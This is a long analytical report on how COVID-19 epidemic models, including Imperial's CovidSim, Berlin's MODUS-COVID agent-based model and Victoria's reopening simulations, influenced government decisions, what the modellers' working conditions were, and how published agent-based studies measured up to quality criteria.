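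Witnesses disagree about what the scientists advised before then. BBC News' *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* reports that Dominic Cummings, Johnson's chief adviser at the time, says the experts "advised us to do almost nothing" and expected the country to reach herd immunity by September. OCMO maintains that the minutes record SAGE's assessment of the epidemic and the measures, and that Whitty and Vallance passed it on. Both sides have reputations to defend. If Cummings is right, people in Downing Street changed course against the official advice, and Ferguson's email to Warner would matter more than anything in SAGE's minutes. If OCMO is right, Imperial's influence went through the committee, and nobody can separate it from that of the other groups.

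The records are also thinnest on how advice reached ministers, which matters most for judging its influence. In mid-March the government set up new ministerial groups, and SAGE's reporting line to COBR, the government's emergency committee, did not last beyond the first months of the pandemic. Vallance told the Inquiry that scientists presented their advice directly at Downing Street meetings between March and May, but that it was less clear how it reached the ministerial groups.

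These documents are good evidence that modelling shaped SAGE's advice and that ministers took the advice seriously. Hallett concluded that by mid-March the governments had received "clear and compelling advice" that no government could have ignored. The documents are weak evidence that Report 9 caused the lockdown, because advisers had been planning restrictions for over a week, ministers already had a worst-case estimate of similar size to Report 9's, and case numbers were getting worse every day. Report 9 may have brought the decision forward by some days, which would have saved many lives at that rate of growth, but nobody can measure this from the minutes.

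### The estimate of 23,000 deaths

The most disputed number in the Inquiry's findings came from a different Imperial model. Hallett concluded that the government should have imposed the lockdown a week earlier. Her report's executive summary said "modelling has established" that deaths in England up to 1 July 2020 would then have been 48% lower, or about 23,000 fewer.

According to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, the 48% came from Ferguson's evidence and an academic paper by Knock and colleagues, and the Inquiry worked out the 23,000 itself. Imperial researchers published that paper in *Science Translational Medicine* in 2021. Their model is compartmental, unlike CovidSim, which follows individuals. It divides the population of each English region by age and stage of infection, treats care homes separately, and estimates its unknown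 values from records of hospital patients, deaths and antibody tests. *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (2023) has one section on "retrospective versus prospective modelling" and another on Imperial's several COVID-19 models.

The complaints about CovidSim's code therefore have no bearing on the 23,000 figure. The missing care homes and the wrong R in March 2020 don't affect it either, because Knock and colleagues estimated transmission from what had actually happened. They calculated that an earlier lockdown would have reduced first-wave deaths from about 48,600 to 25,600, with a 95% range of 15,900 to 38,400. An earlier lockdown could therefore have prevented between roughly 10,000 and 33,000 deaths, but the sentence in the executive summary left out this range.

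Simple arithmetic suggests that the central figure is not extreme. If infections were doubling every four days, starting all measures a week earlier would have cut infections at the start by a factor of about 3.4, and so deaths by about 70%. But this assumes that people would have reduced their contacts just as much a week earlier, when far fewer had died and the news was less frightening. No data can test that assumption, and any estimate that moves the measures earlier without changing their effect relies on it.

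Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two Oxford academics, objected that the Inquiry had presented speculative modelling as settled fact. According to Johnston, they made three main points:

- The model depends on untestable assumptions about how fast the virus was spreading, how people would have reacted and how hospitals would have coped.
- It combines the effect of legal restrictions with that of voluntary changes in behaviour.
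- It was a scenario exercise to inform policy and not a peer-reviewed, replicated study.

The last point is wrong about the source, because Knock and colleagues published their estimate in a peer-reviewed journal and made it after the first wave, too late to inform the decision. The first objection still stands, because peer review does not make the estimate testable. Heneghan and Jefferson also note that the Inquiry contradicted itself when it criticised ministers for failing to understand the difference between forecasts and scenarios, then turned a what-if calculation into a statement about what would have happened.

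The objection about voluntary behaviour is the most important, and the statistics regulator found a related problem. Ed Humpherson, its director general, asked Ferguson what the model had moved, and learned that the calculation started both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier. The 23,000 figure is therefore an estimate for voluntary measures from about 9 March and a lockdown from 16 March, but the Inquiry had presented it as the effect of moving the lockdown alone. Humpherson acknowledged that Knock and colleagues had not spelled out that both were moved.

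The Inquiry also found that earlier voluntary measures might have made the lockdown shorter or even unnecessary. If so, some of the 23,000 deaths might have been avoidable without any legal order, and the figure does not measure how many more the order itself would have prevented.

The Inquiry's secretary, Connah (2026), replied to the regulator on 19 February 2026 in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*. He accepted that "established" was too definitive, and pointed out that the main report uses "estimated" and "could have". He maintained that the finding about timing rested on all the evidence, not on one model, and quoted paragraph 4.227, in which Hallett accepts "the consensus of the evidence before it" that lockdown should have come a week earlier. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry lists the letters on its *Inquiry Module Reports* page and, as Johnston notes, has not withdrawn the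 figure.

Connah's defence is reasonable about the direction of the effect. An epidemic that doubles every few days will be smaller if people cut their contacts sooner, and showing this does not require a detailed model. The defence is less convincing about the size of the effect, because the only number in the summary comes from one research group. Ferguson had already estimated in 2020 that the delay led to about 20,000 deaths, so the later estimate does not independently confirm his. It also covers deaths only up to 1 July 2020. BBC News points out that the Inquiry did not suggest an earlier lockdown would have lowered the United Kingdom's total of 227,000 deaths over the whole pandemic, which depended on much that happened later.

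### What the German group advised and what the government did

In the German record, by contrast, the modellers' advice is public and dated, but the government's side of the exchange is largely missing. The Berlin group sent its MODUS-COVID reports to the federal research ministry, while the chancellor and the heads of the state governments agreed the main restrictions at joint conferences. Readers of the reports can only compare the advice with the decisions that followed.

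Some reports were research updates rather than answers to a question. *MODUS-COVID Bericht vom 20.05.2020* (Müller, Charlton and colleagues, 2020) explained why the first wave had ended. Reported infections, dated by when people fell ill, peaked between 17 and 19 March. The group attributed the peak to the closure of schools, bars and clubs around 14 March, but argued that the peak did not prove the closures were sufficient, because new infections fall at first after a sudden drop in R even if R is still above 1. In the compartmental example at the beginning, 100 infectious people infect 40 others per day. Halving their contacts cuts this to 20, but only about 17 people recover per day, so the number of infectious people keeps growing and new infections soon rise again.

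German case numbers did not rise again. The group ran the simulation with and without the further cuts people made to their activity in the week after 14 March, and concluded that these cuts had been decisive. It also warned the ministry that while R was above 1, forecasts were useful for only a few weeks, because small errors in the data grew along with the epidemic. It was more confident about which measures could offset each other, such as whether masks could make up for reopening.

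This analysis came two weeks after the federal and state governments' 6 May conference on easing restrictions, so it could not have influenced the main decision of that month. It also contained no recommendation. Müller, Charlton and colleagues (2020) reported in *MODUS-COVID Bericht vom 03.07.2020* that moving leisure outdoors had roughly the same effect as closing all schools or halving leisure activities. The rest of the report described a faster compartmental model, which the group hoped would eventually let it design lockdown policies without running the slow agent-based simulation each time.

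The report of 2 October 2020 was much closer to policy advice. Müller and colleagues went through everyday life sector by sector and recommended:

- masks during lessons, more frequent airing and, in an emergency, half-size classes on alternate days
- single offices, masks or mechanical ventilation at work
- continued masks in shops and on public transport, with more than 90% of passengers complying
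- heaters outside restaurants, preferably electric, to keep people outdoors for longer
- labels for venues with mechanical ventilation, and plans to reduce crowding in those without it

They thought these measures were strong enough in the first three areas that going further there would achieve little. They also wanted employers to make workplaces safe without relying on school closures to keep parents at home.

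The same report criticised Berlin's warning system, which tracked hospital beds, the number of new infections, and their growth. Müller and colleagues argued that the city should act as soon as new infections per 100,000 people crossed their threshold, even if the other two indicators were still fine. At that point health offices could no longer trace contacts, and restrictions on exposed people alone would have to give way to restrictions on everyone. Müller and colleagues wanted to keep infections low to protect contact tracing, long before hospitals came under pressure.

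Three weeks later, on 23 October, the group sent the ministry its online R calculator. On 28 October, the chancellor and the state leaders agreed on what Germans called the "lockdown light". Nagel and colleagues list its main measures as closing restaurants, bars, theatres, gyms and swimming pools, banning overnight stays for tourists, limiting meetings to ten people and encouraging work from home.

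The emphasis on leisure fits the calculator's main result, and the timing fits too. But the details go against the group's advice, which was to reduce crowding in large venues instead of closing them. The group had estimated that visits to friends, private parties and commercial venues each accounted for about a third of indoor leisure time. Closing the venues therefore left about two thirds of that time restricted only by the limit of ten people, although the group did not think any number of guests in a private home was safe.

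Germany also did not follow the group's advice on workplaces, although masks there lowered R far more in the calculator than the school measures did. Employees did not have to wear a mask if each had at least ten square metres of space, or less if the employer put up plastic screens. Nagel and colleagues cite research from 2021 suggesting that such screens can make matters worse. Switzerland ordered a version of what the group had advised. When German infections stayed high, government leaders decided on 13 December to close schools and most shops and to limit gatherings to five people from two households.

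It is harder to tell whether the group influenced the curfews of 2021. In April 2021 parliament passed the "federal emergency brake", which imposed a curfew from 22:00 in districts with many infections. The group had given the ministry estimates for curfews starting at 21:00 and 23:00 the previous October, and Nagel and Müller had given parliament new figures that April. Legislators therefore had access to the group's work, but this does not show that the figures persuaded anyone, and Cologne had ordered its own curfew before the federal law.

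The phone data show that people in North Rhine-Westphalia, the state that includes Cologne, went out much less in the evening once the curfew was in force, but there was no visible change in many other states. The calculator's estimate assumed that people would give up their evening leisure, so it gives no reason to expect any effect where they did not. The courts in Cologne upheld the local curfew because of the threat to hospitals. Nagel and colleagues suggest that regions may have had different problems and that there may have been too little time to write federal rules that accounted for them.

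The group also describes a case in which the government acted against the evidence. In early 2021 total infections were falling, but infections with the Alpha variant were rising, so it was clear even without a model that existing measures would not contain the variant. People still increased their activity from about 80% to 90% of normal between mid-February and mid-March. On 3 March the chancellor and state leaders agreed on a step-by-step plan for reopening, which in the group's view merely followed what people were already doing.

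Advice and policy matched most closely on boosters. The EpiSim group recommended them in October 2021, and on 18 November Germany's vaccination committee recommended them for all adults. But data from Israel had already suggested that a third dose restored protection, so the committee had good reason to recommend boosters even without the group's advice.

The reports show that the group usually delivered its advice in time, but they contain little evidence that the government used it. The government mostly did something else when the group's advice was unusual, as on crowding and masks at desks, and when policy matched the advice, other evidence also supported that policy. Comparing advice with policy can miss influence on details, or on officials who argued for the group's proposals and lost, but the comparison does not support the idea that a simulation determined Germany's restrictions.

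### The German group's review in 2023

In February 2023 the group reviewed three years of the pandemic and concluded that there were alternatives to the package of measures in each wave, but that dropping one kind of measure would have required another to stop infections growing. Their main example is the school closure of December 2020, which the government could have avoided only by restricting work or private visits instead, or by halving classes.

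Both conclusions follow from the way the model adds up contributions to R, and they are more robust than any single number in it. The logic would still hold if the estimate of 0.1 for schools were wrong by a factor of two. But the choice of replacement might change, because masks at work may be enough to replace a reduction of 0.1 but not 0.2.

The review also argues that earlier action would have made the second wave much smaller. The group illustrated this with reported figures for the fourth wave, comparing measures that start when weekly infections reach 200 per 100,000 people with measures that start two weeks earlier. As with the British estimate, the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

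Nagel and colleagues criticise the government for rarely giving clear aims for its decisions, at least in public, and propose two strategies for a future pandemic. The first would keep R below 1 until a vaccine or drug is available, by introducing measures as early as possible and easing them only while R stays below 1. The second would aim only to prevent hospitals from being overloaded several times over. Modellers would forecast at least two weeks ahead, and the government would bring R below 1 if the forecast crossed a preset limit. After about two weeks, modellers would recalibrate the model and check whether the measures had worked. The group also wants health offices in some towns to record where people catch the virus, including whether from a visitor or from someone they live with.

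The British Inquiry similarly complained that the government never gave SAGE clear objectives. The lack of objectives also makes a model's influence hard to trace, because its result is then one of many arguments behind a decision. If a government had announced that it would close venues once a forecast exceeded a certain number of hospital patients, anyone could check whether the forecast triggered the decision.

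### Victoria's reopening plan

On 6 September 2020, during a long lockdown in Melbourne, the premier of the Australian state of Victoria, Daniel Andrews, announced a plan that tied each step of reopening to a date and a number of cases. The first larger step, on 28 September, required an average of 30 to 50 new cases a day over two weeks. The next, on 26 October, required an average below five, with fewer than five cases from an unknown source in the same period. The last step, on 23 November, required two weeks without new cases. Andrews justified the caution with simulations from an agent-based model by researchers at the University of Melbourne and the University of New England, in which reopening too early was likely to bring the epidemic back.

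Agent-based models suit this question because chance matters a lot when few people are infected. Suppose that after reopening each infected person infects 1.2 others on average, with the number varying at random. A chain of infections that starts with one person then has about a 69% chance of dying out. With five such people, the chance that all the chains die out is about 15%, and with 25 it is below 0.01%. A simple compartmental model cannot show this because it uses averages, so its epidemic grows whenever R is above 1. The exact percentages depend on how unevenly people spread the virus, and more chains die out if a few people cause most infections.

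The dispute over the thresholds was largely about contact tracing. Scott Morrison, the prime minister, objected that Sydney would have been under curfew under Victoria's rules, although New South Wales was controlling its outbreaks with most businesses open. If tracing holds R below 1, every chain of transmission dies out, and waiting for fewer than five cases a day prolongs lockdown by weeks for little gain. The low threshold makes sense if tracing is weaker, as it had been in Victoria that winter. The simulation could not settle the dispute because its result depended on how well the modellers expected health officials to trace contacts after reopening.

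Cases fell quickly, and Victoria recorded none on 26 October. Shops and restaurants in Melbourne reopened two days later. This does not prove that the threshold was right, because the city never tried a higher one.

Victoria's plan is stronger evidence of influence than anything in the British or German papers. The state government had the simulations before it decided, cited them in public and wrote down the numbers that would lead it to act. It could still have chosen caution first and used the modelling to defend that choice. The national vaccination target of 2021 has the clearest record of any case here, because the national government commissioned the work, received results for several levels of coverage and then chose one of them. Even then, the model only narrowed the choice, because the government also considered the cost of lockdowns.

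## What modellers say about working for governments

Modellers' own accounts give some of the detail about their working conditions that minutes and dated reports mostly leave out. Much of this concerns the strain of delivering results on a government's timetable and in a form it could use. Modellers faced deadlines of a few days, estimates due every week, questions set by officials, and requests for a single number or colour when the model gave a range. Public attacks added to the strain once governments published the results.

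Most of the British accounts come from modellers of all kinds, but they also apply to CovidSim, the agent-based model from Imperial, because Imperial's team delivered its work through the same committees.

### How SPI-M-O handled a question

Brooks-Pollock, Danon and colleagues (2021), who contributed to SPI-M-O's work, describe the group in *Modelling that shaped the early COVID-19 pandemic response in the UK*. It first met about the new virus on 27 January 2020 and then met at least once a week. It grew to about 50 modellers, most of whom volunteered their time on top of their university jobs. One member attended 100 of 104 meetings, according to a witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry.

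Every week the group estimated R and the growth rate of the epidemic. It also answered particular questions, such as what would happen if schools reopened. A typical question went through these steps:

1. Officials asked for advice on a policy.
2. Scientists in the civil service, who formed the group's secretariat, worked with its chairs to turn the request into something a model could answer.
3. At least two teams analysed the question independently.
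4. Members criticised one another's results at the weekly meeting. Their unofficial motto was "Tell me why I am wrong".
5. The chairs and the secretariat turned the results into a consensus statement for SAGE.

Angela McLean, the executive co-chair, signed off those statements. In her witness statement, she said officials also asked her how to word their requests. At a hearing of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), she recalled telling colleagues that a detail they found fascinating did not matter for the policy question and that they should move on.

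Using several independent teams was a safeguard, because a bug or an odd assumption in one model would make its results differ from those of the others. But comparing models could not correct a badly chosen question, since every team received the same one. According to the Institute for Government's *Science advice in a crisis* (2020), poorly formulated questions made it harder for SAGE to give useful answers. An official paper on SAGE also acknowledges short timescales and duplicate commissions.

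The modellers' most serious complaint was that they did not know what the government wanted to achieve. In openDemocracy's *Government's pandemic modellers 'weren't given key policy information'*, Graham Medley, the group's academic co-chair, says that modellers cannot build a policy-neutral model and had to guess what ministers would do. Suppose 1,000 people catch the virus in one round of infections, R is 1.5, and new restrictions would lower it to 0.8. Six rounds later, there are about 920 new infections if the government acts after two rounds, and about 3,240 if it acts after four. The delay alone makes the projection 3.5 times higher.

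The member who attended 100 meetings assumed the aim was to save lives and reduce cases, but said the government never clearly stated this aim. If ministers wanted advice that took the economy into account, they needed to say so.

Contact improved in January 2021, when the Cabinet Office began sending people to SPI-M-O meetings. The modellers gathered that ministers wanted to avoid a major surge over the next six months, so they could recommend lifting restrictions slowly and in order, with enough time for the data to show the effect of each step before the next. Matt Keeling, another modeller, told the Inquiry that good dialogue began only then. These witnesses had an interest in blaming the government for earlier failures, but Hallett also found that SAGE lacked clear objectives.

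### Fast work that journals did not want

Modellers often take six months or several years to develop a complex model, but in early 2020 they had results within days. Ferguson recalls that Imperial's team grew from five people for its first analysis of the outbreak in Wuhan to about 80 staff and students by mid-March.

Peer review at academic journals takes months, and by then new data had often made a paper out of date, so a single rejection could mean that it never appeared. Researchers turned to preprints, which are posted before peer review and so lack its quality checks.

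Some of the most useful work was too simple to publish. Brooks-Pollock and colleagues give the example of a few lines of arithmetic that could help a minister decide whether to relax restrictions over Christmas 2020. The speed at which infections grow or shrink depends on how far R is from 1. If R is 2 during the holiday and 0.8 in the lockdown that follows, the distances are 1 and 0.2. Infections grow five times as fast as they later shrink, so each day of relaxation takes five days of lockdown to undo.

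Another problem was that governments need several teams to reach a result independently, but scientists usually give credit to the first team to publish it. A researcher who spent three weeks confirming someone else's estimate helped ministers, but the work counted for little in a job application.

Brooks-Pollock and colleagues collected 20 papers that had informed British policy in the first half of 2020. They did not require authors to update their analyses, so the collection preserves what modellers told the government at the time. That makes it more useful for judging the advice than papers corrected with hindsight.

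### What the work cost the modellers

*Improving modelling for epidemic responses* (Sherratt, Carnegie and colleagues, 2024) describes a one-day workshop on 28 March 2023, where 27 people who had worked on the British response discussed how it had affected them. The participants were 25 researchers and two support staff from five universities and the UK Health Security Agency. They ranged from junior to senior, and several, including Ferguson, had served on SPI-M-O or SAGE.

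An outside facilitator ran the day under a rule that nobody would reveal who had said what. Participants interviewed each other in pairs, then formed groups of four and wrote common themes on sticky notes. In the afternoon they drafted recommendations and marked their priorities with stickers. Four of them later sorted the notes into themes, and all 27 participants are listed as authors of the paper.

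When the organisers asked for one word to describe the pandemic, some participants chose "exciting" or "valuable", and several chose "stressful" or "exhausting". Of the 18 who answered a question about future pandemic responses, 17 said not enough was happening to improve them.

Many participants felt that their universities had not protected them during the response or afterwards, for example when journalists and members of the public attacked them. They worked on short-term contracts because their salaries depended on research grants, and they felt pressure to understate the staff time a project needed so that the project would fit a funder's budget.

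Teams relied on one or two people for essential tasks. These people found it hard to refuse work and were often too busy to train anyone to relieve them. Participants at every level described overwork and burnout, with effects that included depression and anxiety. None could name any measure that had been in place to deal with this. The burden was often heavier for women, who did more of the caring at home, and for foreign researchers with visa problems or families abroad.

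Advising governments could damage a career. Modellers could not list confidential reports as publications on their CVs, and universities gave little credit for software or policy papers. Some modellers gave up teaching and other opportunities, while senior or well-connected colleagues received most of the recognition. Junior modellers often had no access to the meetings where their results were used, so they missed information they needed.

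The participants made more than 90 suggestions and chose five priorities:

- Universities and funders should reward work for an epidemic response, for instance by counting it towards doctorates and promotion.
- Universities and public health agencies should create joint posts and regularly review who does what.
- Response teams should have enough staff, stable funding and psychological support.
- Governments should quickly publish the minutes of advisory meetings and make it easier for other scientists to contribute.
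- Employers should encourage people to take leave and respect working hours.

The evidence is a small group of modellers' own accounts of their experiences. The modellers had no comparison group and did not measure hours, sick leave or resignations. Sherratt and colleagues suspect that their conclusions are too moderate, because most participants were based in London and few people who had left the field could attend. The conclusions could also be too negative, because people with grievances have more reason to spend a day discussing them. The participants did not separate the effects of the pandemic from problems that researchers on short contracts have in any year.

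Other evidence supports the complaint about public attacks. In openDemocracy's *Publishing SAGE advice led to abuse of scientists, Covid inquiry told*, Stuart Wainwright, who directed the Government Office for Science, says it was right to publish SAGE's papers but a problem that the government published no other advice. Some SAGE members needed counselling and security advice. Hallett's inquiry similarly concluded that ministers' repeated claim to be "following the science" gave the false impression that SAGE alone determined their decisions, and may have contributed to the threats and abuse (reprinted in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry*, 2025).

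### A dashboard for German mayors

In *Agentenbasierte Modellierung und Simulation im Pandemiemanagement*, Hälterlein (2023) gives an outsider's account of modellers on a state-funded German project, separate from EpiSim, that built a prototype to help towns manage a pandemic. He interviewed people who worked on the prototype, analysed their publications and attended a public presentation of the results.

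The prototype used an agent-based model of a city whose agents could refuse masks, attend illegal gatherings or quarantine voluntarily. Users saw the current situation on a dashboard, chose measures, and watched how the simulated epidemic changed. One interviewee compared the prototype to an aircraft cockpit, with instruments that show the situation and controls that change it.

The same interviewee avoided the word "forecast" because repeated runs give a range of outcomes, and reality might lie outside even that range. He compared this to someone who throws a die a hundred times, sees only the numbers one to six, and does not realise that the die has ten sides. A ten-sided die would almost never show only those numbers in a hundred throws, but there is about an 8% chance of it in five. The comparison fits a model that its users have run only a few times. It also fits a model that leaves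 out something important, because more runs would not reveal the missing outcomes.

The dashboard did not show this uncertainty. It gave each situation a "pandemic pressure score" from 1 to 100 in each of four areas: public health, the load on the health system, the economic and social burden, and critical infrastructure. Hälterlein objects that a precise score looks like a prediction, even though the developers rejected that idea. He suggests always displaying the probability that the score is wrong.

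The dashboard also showed the scores as green, yellow or red, after a partner city told the developers that its mayor needed something like a traffic light. Hälterlein accepts that a mayor in a hurry cannot consider everything. But no simulation can determine the score at which yellow becomes red, so whoever sets the threshold makes a political judgement that the mayor may not notice.

A single number can be misleading even when it is correct, as Brooks-Pollock and colleagues illustrate with estimates of R in Britain. The estimates were between 1.2 and 1.5 or higher in August and September 2020, when cases were rising slowly from a low level. In December they were only 1.1 to 1.4, but hospital admissions were rapidly becoming unmanageable because far more people were already infected.

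Hälterlein's third criticism is that the dashboard offered only measures that governments had already used against infectious diseases, so a mayor could compare those but not discover new ones. The Berlin group was less restricted in its reports to the research ministry, where it could propose measures such as reducing crowding at events instead of banning them.

He has good evidence of how the developers designed the dashboard, but weaker evidence of how it would affect decisions. He did not observe a mayor using it in a crisis, and the claim that users would trust the score too much comes from earlier research on other decision-support systems.

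One interviewee also criticised scientists who tell politicians that their findings leave only one course of action. Ferguson argues similarly in his witness statement that scientists should explain the likely effects of different policies but should not use their public role to campaign for one. He says they have no more democratic right to decide than other citizens, and that ministers may stop trusting advisers who campaign. He acknowledges that scientists may feel morally obliged to speak out when every day matters. He also says he never discussed anything with a minister during the pandemic.

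The line between advising on policy and choosing it is hard to keep in practice. Ferguson and colleagues themselves recommended suppression in Report 9 without considering its economic or ethical consequences. A simulation can show that mitigation would overwhelm hospitals, but concluding that the government must choose suppression also requires a judgement that preventing this is worth the restrictions. The Berlin group made recommendations too, and later argued that governments should state their aims openly. A modeller can then recommend the measure that best achieves those aims without choosing them.

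### Kai Nagel on advising the ministry

Nagel described the Berlin group's work in an interview with Physik Journal (2021). The team's first results covered practical questions, such as what would happen if half of all employees worked from home or if public transport ran twice as many vehicles.

He acknowledged that the team had predicted the autumn rise of 2020 too late and had then changed the model. He said this was because people go outside at about 17°C in spring but go indoors below 22°C in autumn. The paper published that October used a threshold of 25°C for autumn. The two autumn figures may not measure quite the same thing, but they suggest that the team was still adjusting this part of the model while advising the government.

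Nagel's rule was to use as few parameters as possible and to add one only if it represented a real phenomenon. This keeps a team from adding meaningless corrections until the model fits the data, though the team can still misjudge how large a real phenomenon's effect is.

The group of transport researchers was one of the federal government's main sources of agent-based simulations. It passed its results on to politicians, and the research ministry funded the predictions. The researchers expected to return to their main subject, and Nagel had hoped that vaccination would make the virus less relevant after the summer. He called the epidemic work a second line of research and did not want to give up his traffic simulations, which help to plan the reduction of carbon emissions from transport.

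In the Berlin University Alliance's interview *Mathematics for a better future*, the interviewer says that Nagel's results were the basis for political decisions. Nagel agrees and describes the phone data and the model, but doesn't name any of the decisions. He doesn't mention overwork or abuse in either interview, so the British complaints may not apply to his group.

### What the pressure did to the models

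These accounts describe some effects on the models themselves. Teams needed results quickly, so they adapted older models, and CovidSim kept an assumption about schools that was based on influenza. Medley's group had to guess future policy, which directly affects projections. Brooks-Pollock and colleagues concede that SPI-M-O put less emphasis on reproducibility. It relied instead on members reviewing one another's methods and on comparing several models, although some groups checked their code internally.

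Other effects are plausible but not demonstrated. The workshop participants believed that rewarding individuals instead of teams harmed the quality of the science, but they gave no example of a wrong result. Exhausted people who are solely responsible for a task probably make more mistakes, but nobody counted them. Haste may have caused the input file error that left universities open in one of Report 9's scenarios, but modellers with plenty of time make such errors too. Neither Brooks-Pollock and colleagues nor the workshop participants report that officials asked for a particular result, which would have been a much more serious problem.

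Whitty also made a good argument in 2015 for accepting some loss of quality. He wrote that a paper that is 80% right before a decision is worth ten that are 95% right afterwards, provided that its authors make clear what they sacrificed for speed. Report 9 came in time for the decision but only partly met this condition, because Ferguson and colleagues did not vary most of its inputs.

### Attempts to improve the arrangements

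In its March 2026 response to the Inquiry's recommendations, the British government said that SAGE participants already receive guidance on their role, access to wellbeing services, and advice on personal and online security (UK Government, 2026). It will review these terms by 2027 and write guidance on when to compensate universities whose staff spend long periods on SAGE. It intends to publish SAGE's papers as soon as practicable in future emergencies, but reserves the right to withhold some. These commitments would help senior advisers more than the junior researchers who run the simulations and never attend SAGE.

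In March 2024 the workshop's organisers asked all 27 participants whether there had been progress on 12 recommendations, and 14 replied. Sherratt, Carnegie and colleagues (2025) report in *Improving modelling for epidemic response* that "no change" was the most common answer for every recommendation. Respondents noticed more collaboration between universities and public health agencies, but were most pessimistic about stable funding for response teams. One wrote that "funders and the public have already lost interest in epidemic preparedness". People with strong views were probably more likely to reply, so the survey is weak evidence about the field as a whole.

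German modellers advised decision-makers during the pandemic without much coordination. Germany then created a permanent network for them, the Modeling Network for Severe Infectious Diseases (MONID), which began in May 2022 with funding from the federal research ministry. It consists of ten research consortia, three of them associate members, and a coordinating office. The funding call, which Gesundheitsindustrie BW published, was for lasting exchange between modellers as well as new research. The network's website also presents MODUS-Covid, the project behind EpiSim.

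The network's joint statements give scenarios rather than the single number that Hälterlein criticised. MONID's *Szenarien für den Verlauf der SARS-CoV-2-Pandemie im Winter 2022/23* presents three. If no new variant appeared, the modellers expected a winter wave that would probably not overburden hospitals. The network's third statement gives four scenarios for the following winter, with different assumptions about immunity, the risk of needing hospital care and the mix of variants. The network also works with the Robert Koch Institute. At their joint workshop in October 2025, Kühn (2025) began *Agent-based models* by explaining what such models are.

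Funding is still short-term. RESPINOW, one of the first consortia, ran from May 2022 to April 2025, according to its final report, *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on intra- and post-pandemic burden of respiratory infections* (Priesemann, 2025). Pandemic PACT's *MONID* lists a project in the network's second phase that runs from 2026 to 2028. Researchers on three-year grants have the same insecurity that the British modellers complained about. The network also has not had to advise in an emergency like that of March 2020, when a ministry needs an answer within days and modellers have hardly any data.

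## What reviews of the published studies found

SPI-M-O had about 50 members, but journals published hundreds of agent-based studies of COVID-19, and two thirds of them offered their results to policymakers. *All Models Are Wrong, But Can They Be Useful?* (Von Hoene, Von Hoene and colleagues, 2025) scored 536 of these studies against nine criteria for a useful model. Most of the criteria come from standards that other researchers proposed in the first months of the pandemic.

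### Standards proposed in 2020

On 31 March 2020, two weeks after Report 9, Squazzoni, Polhill and colleagues (2020), in *Computational Models That Matter During a Global Pandemic Outbreak*, asked everyone building agent-based models of COVID-19 to do three things:

- build them with open-source software, so that reviewers and other teams can run them
- describe them in a standard format
- put the code and its documentation in a permanent online archive before sending a paper to a journal

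Their main example of what could go wrong was Imperial's model, whose code nobody outside the college had yet seen. They admitted that these practices took time, but argued that the field would gain credibility in the long run. A minister who needed an answer that week might not have accepted the delay. But a team can upload its code as it stands in very little time, whereas writing a full description can take weeks.

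The usual format for describing an agent-based model is the ODD protocol (Overview, Design concepts, Details). The overview gives the model's purpose, the kinds of agent and the order of events. The design concepts include how agents interact and where the model uses randomness. The details give the starting conditions and every rule in full. *The ODD protocol for describing agent-based and other simulation models* (Grimm, Railsback and colleagues, 2020) added sections on a model's rationale and evaluation. ODD does not cover what researchers do with the finished model, so *Describing simulation experiments* (Grimm, 2020) recommends a separate section on calibration, experiments and analysis.

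In *Five ways to ensure that models serve society*, Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues (2020) were more concerned with overconfidence than with documentation. They wanted modellers to vary all uncertain inputs at once, recheck a model whenever they use it for a new purpose, and say what they do not know. They also warned that adding detail can make predictions worse, because every extra input brings its own error. Later tests of CovidSim partly support this, since its detailed geography hardly affected the number of deaths it predicted.

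One of their examples of false precision was Report 9's estimate of 510,000 deaths. Ferguson and colleagues got a range of 410,000 to 550,000 for this scenario by varying only R. Even that range is much too narrow. Report 9 put the death rate among infected people between 0.4% and 1.4%, and applying those limits to the same epidemic gives about 230,000 to 790,000 deaths. The low end would still have overwhelmed intensive care, so the false precision probably did not change the choice between mitigation and suppression. It matters more for decisions that depend on the exact size of the epidemic, such as how many hospital beds to add.

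### How the review chose and scored the studies

Von Hoene and colleagues collected criticisms of COVID-19 modelling from expert commentaries published in 2020 and 2021, and kept every criterion that appeared in at least two commentaries. In the journal version of January 2026, they describe the resulting set of criteria as neither validated nor exhaustive.

The list leans towards one research community. Polhill and Edmonds, who co-wrote the call by Squazzoni and colleagues, also co-wrote the 2020 update of ODD. Epidemiologists often describe their models in long technical appendices instead, so a study without ODD may still be well documented.

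The team searched four databases on 30 January 2024 for papers published since the start of 2020. The search found 902 records, 893 from Web of Science and only three from PubMed, the main database of medical research. Something was wrong with the PubMed search, because 83 of the studies in the final sample appeared in *Scientific Reports*, *PLoS ONE* and *PLoS Computational Biology*, all of which PubMed covers. The review therefore depends almost entirely on Web of Science. *Mapping the landscape of individual-based models for respiratory pathogen transmission* (Mhade, Bhosekar and colleagues, 2026) found 855 studies, although it included other respiratory diseases and one more year. Missing studies would distort Von Hoene's percentages only if they differed from the ones the search found.

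After removing duplicates and records that were not journal or conference papers, the team had 860 papers left. Two people independently read each title and abstract and excluded 282. At least two people then read the full text of the other 578 and excluded 42 more. To be included, a paper had to be in English and simulate the spread of COVID-19 from person to person.

Two reviewers then scored each of the 536 papers separately. They gave the same answer 74% of the time on average, ranging from 69% to 84% across pairs of reviewers. Much of this agreement could be due to chance. If 35% of studies meet a criterion, two people who randomly guess "yes" 35% of the time will agree on about 55% of the papers. A senior researcher settled the disagreements, but differences of a few percentage points between groups of studies still mean little.

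### What the studies reported

The table shows the share of studies that met each criterion. The review accepted four kinds of evaluation: validation, verification, calibration and sensitivity analysis (testing how much the results change when the inputs change).

| Criterion | All (536) | Claimed policy use (354) | Made no such claim (182) | Published 2020 (58) | Published 2023 (113) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
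| Open-source agent-based software | 20% | 22% | 15% | 26% | 19% |
| Standard format such as ODD | 7% | 8% | 4% | 5% | 8% |
| Assumptions and limitations both stated | 62% | 65% | 57% | 53% | 70% |
| Code available for download | 41% | 39% | 45% | 40% | 41% |
| Built on an existing model | 36% | 34% | 42% | 24% | 40% |
| Authors from several disciplines | 63% | 64% | 61% | 52% | 64% |
| Stakeholders involved | 14% | 17% | 7% | 5% | 17% |
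| Any evaluation | 76% | 80% | 69% | 59% | 81% |
| *of which validation* | 35% | 41% | 24% | 22% | 43% |
| Uncertainty quantified | 76% | 79% | 70% | 69% | 73% |

The 76% for evaluation is generous because a study met this criterion by doing any one of the four things. Only 12 studies, about 2%, described a framework that combined all four.

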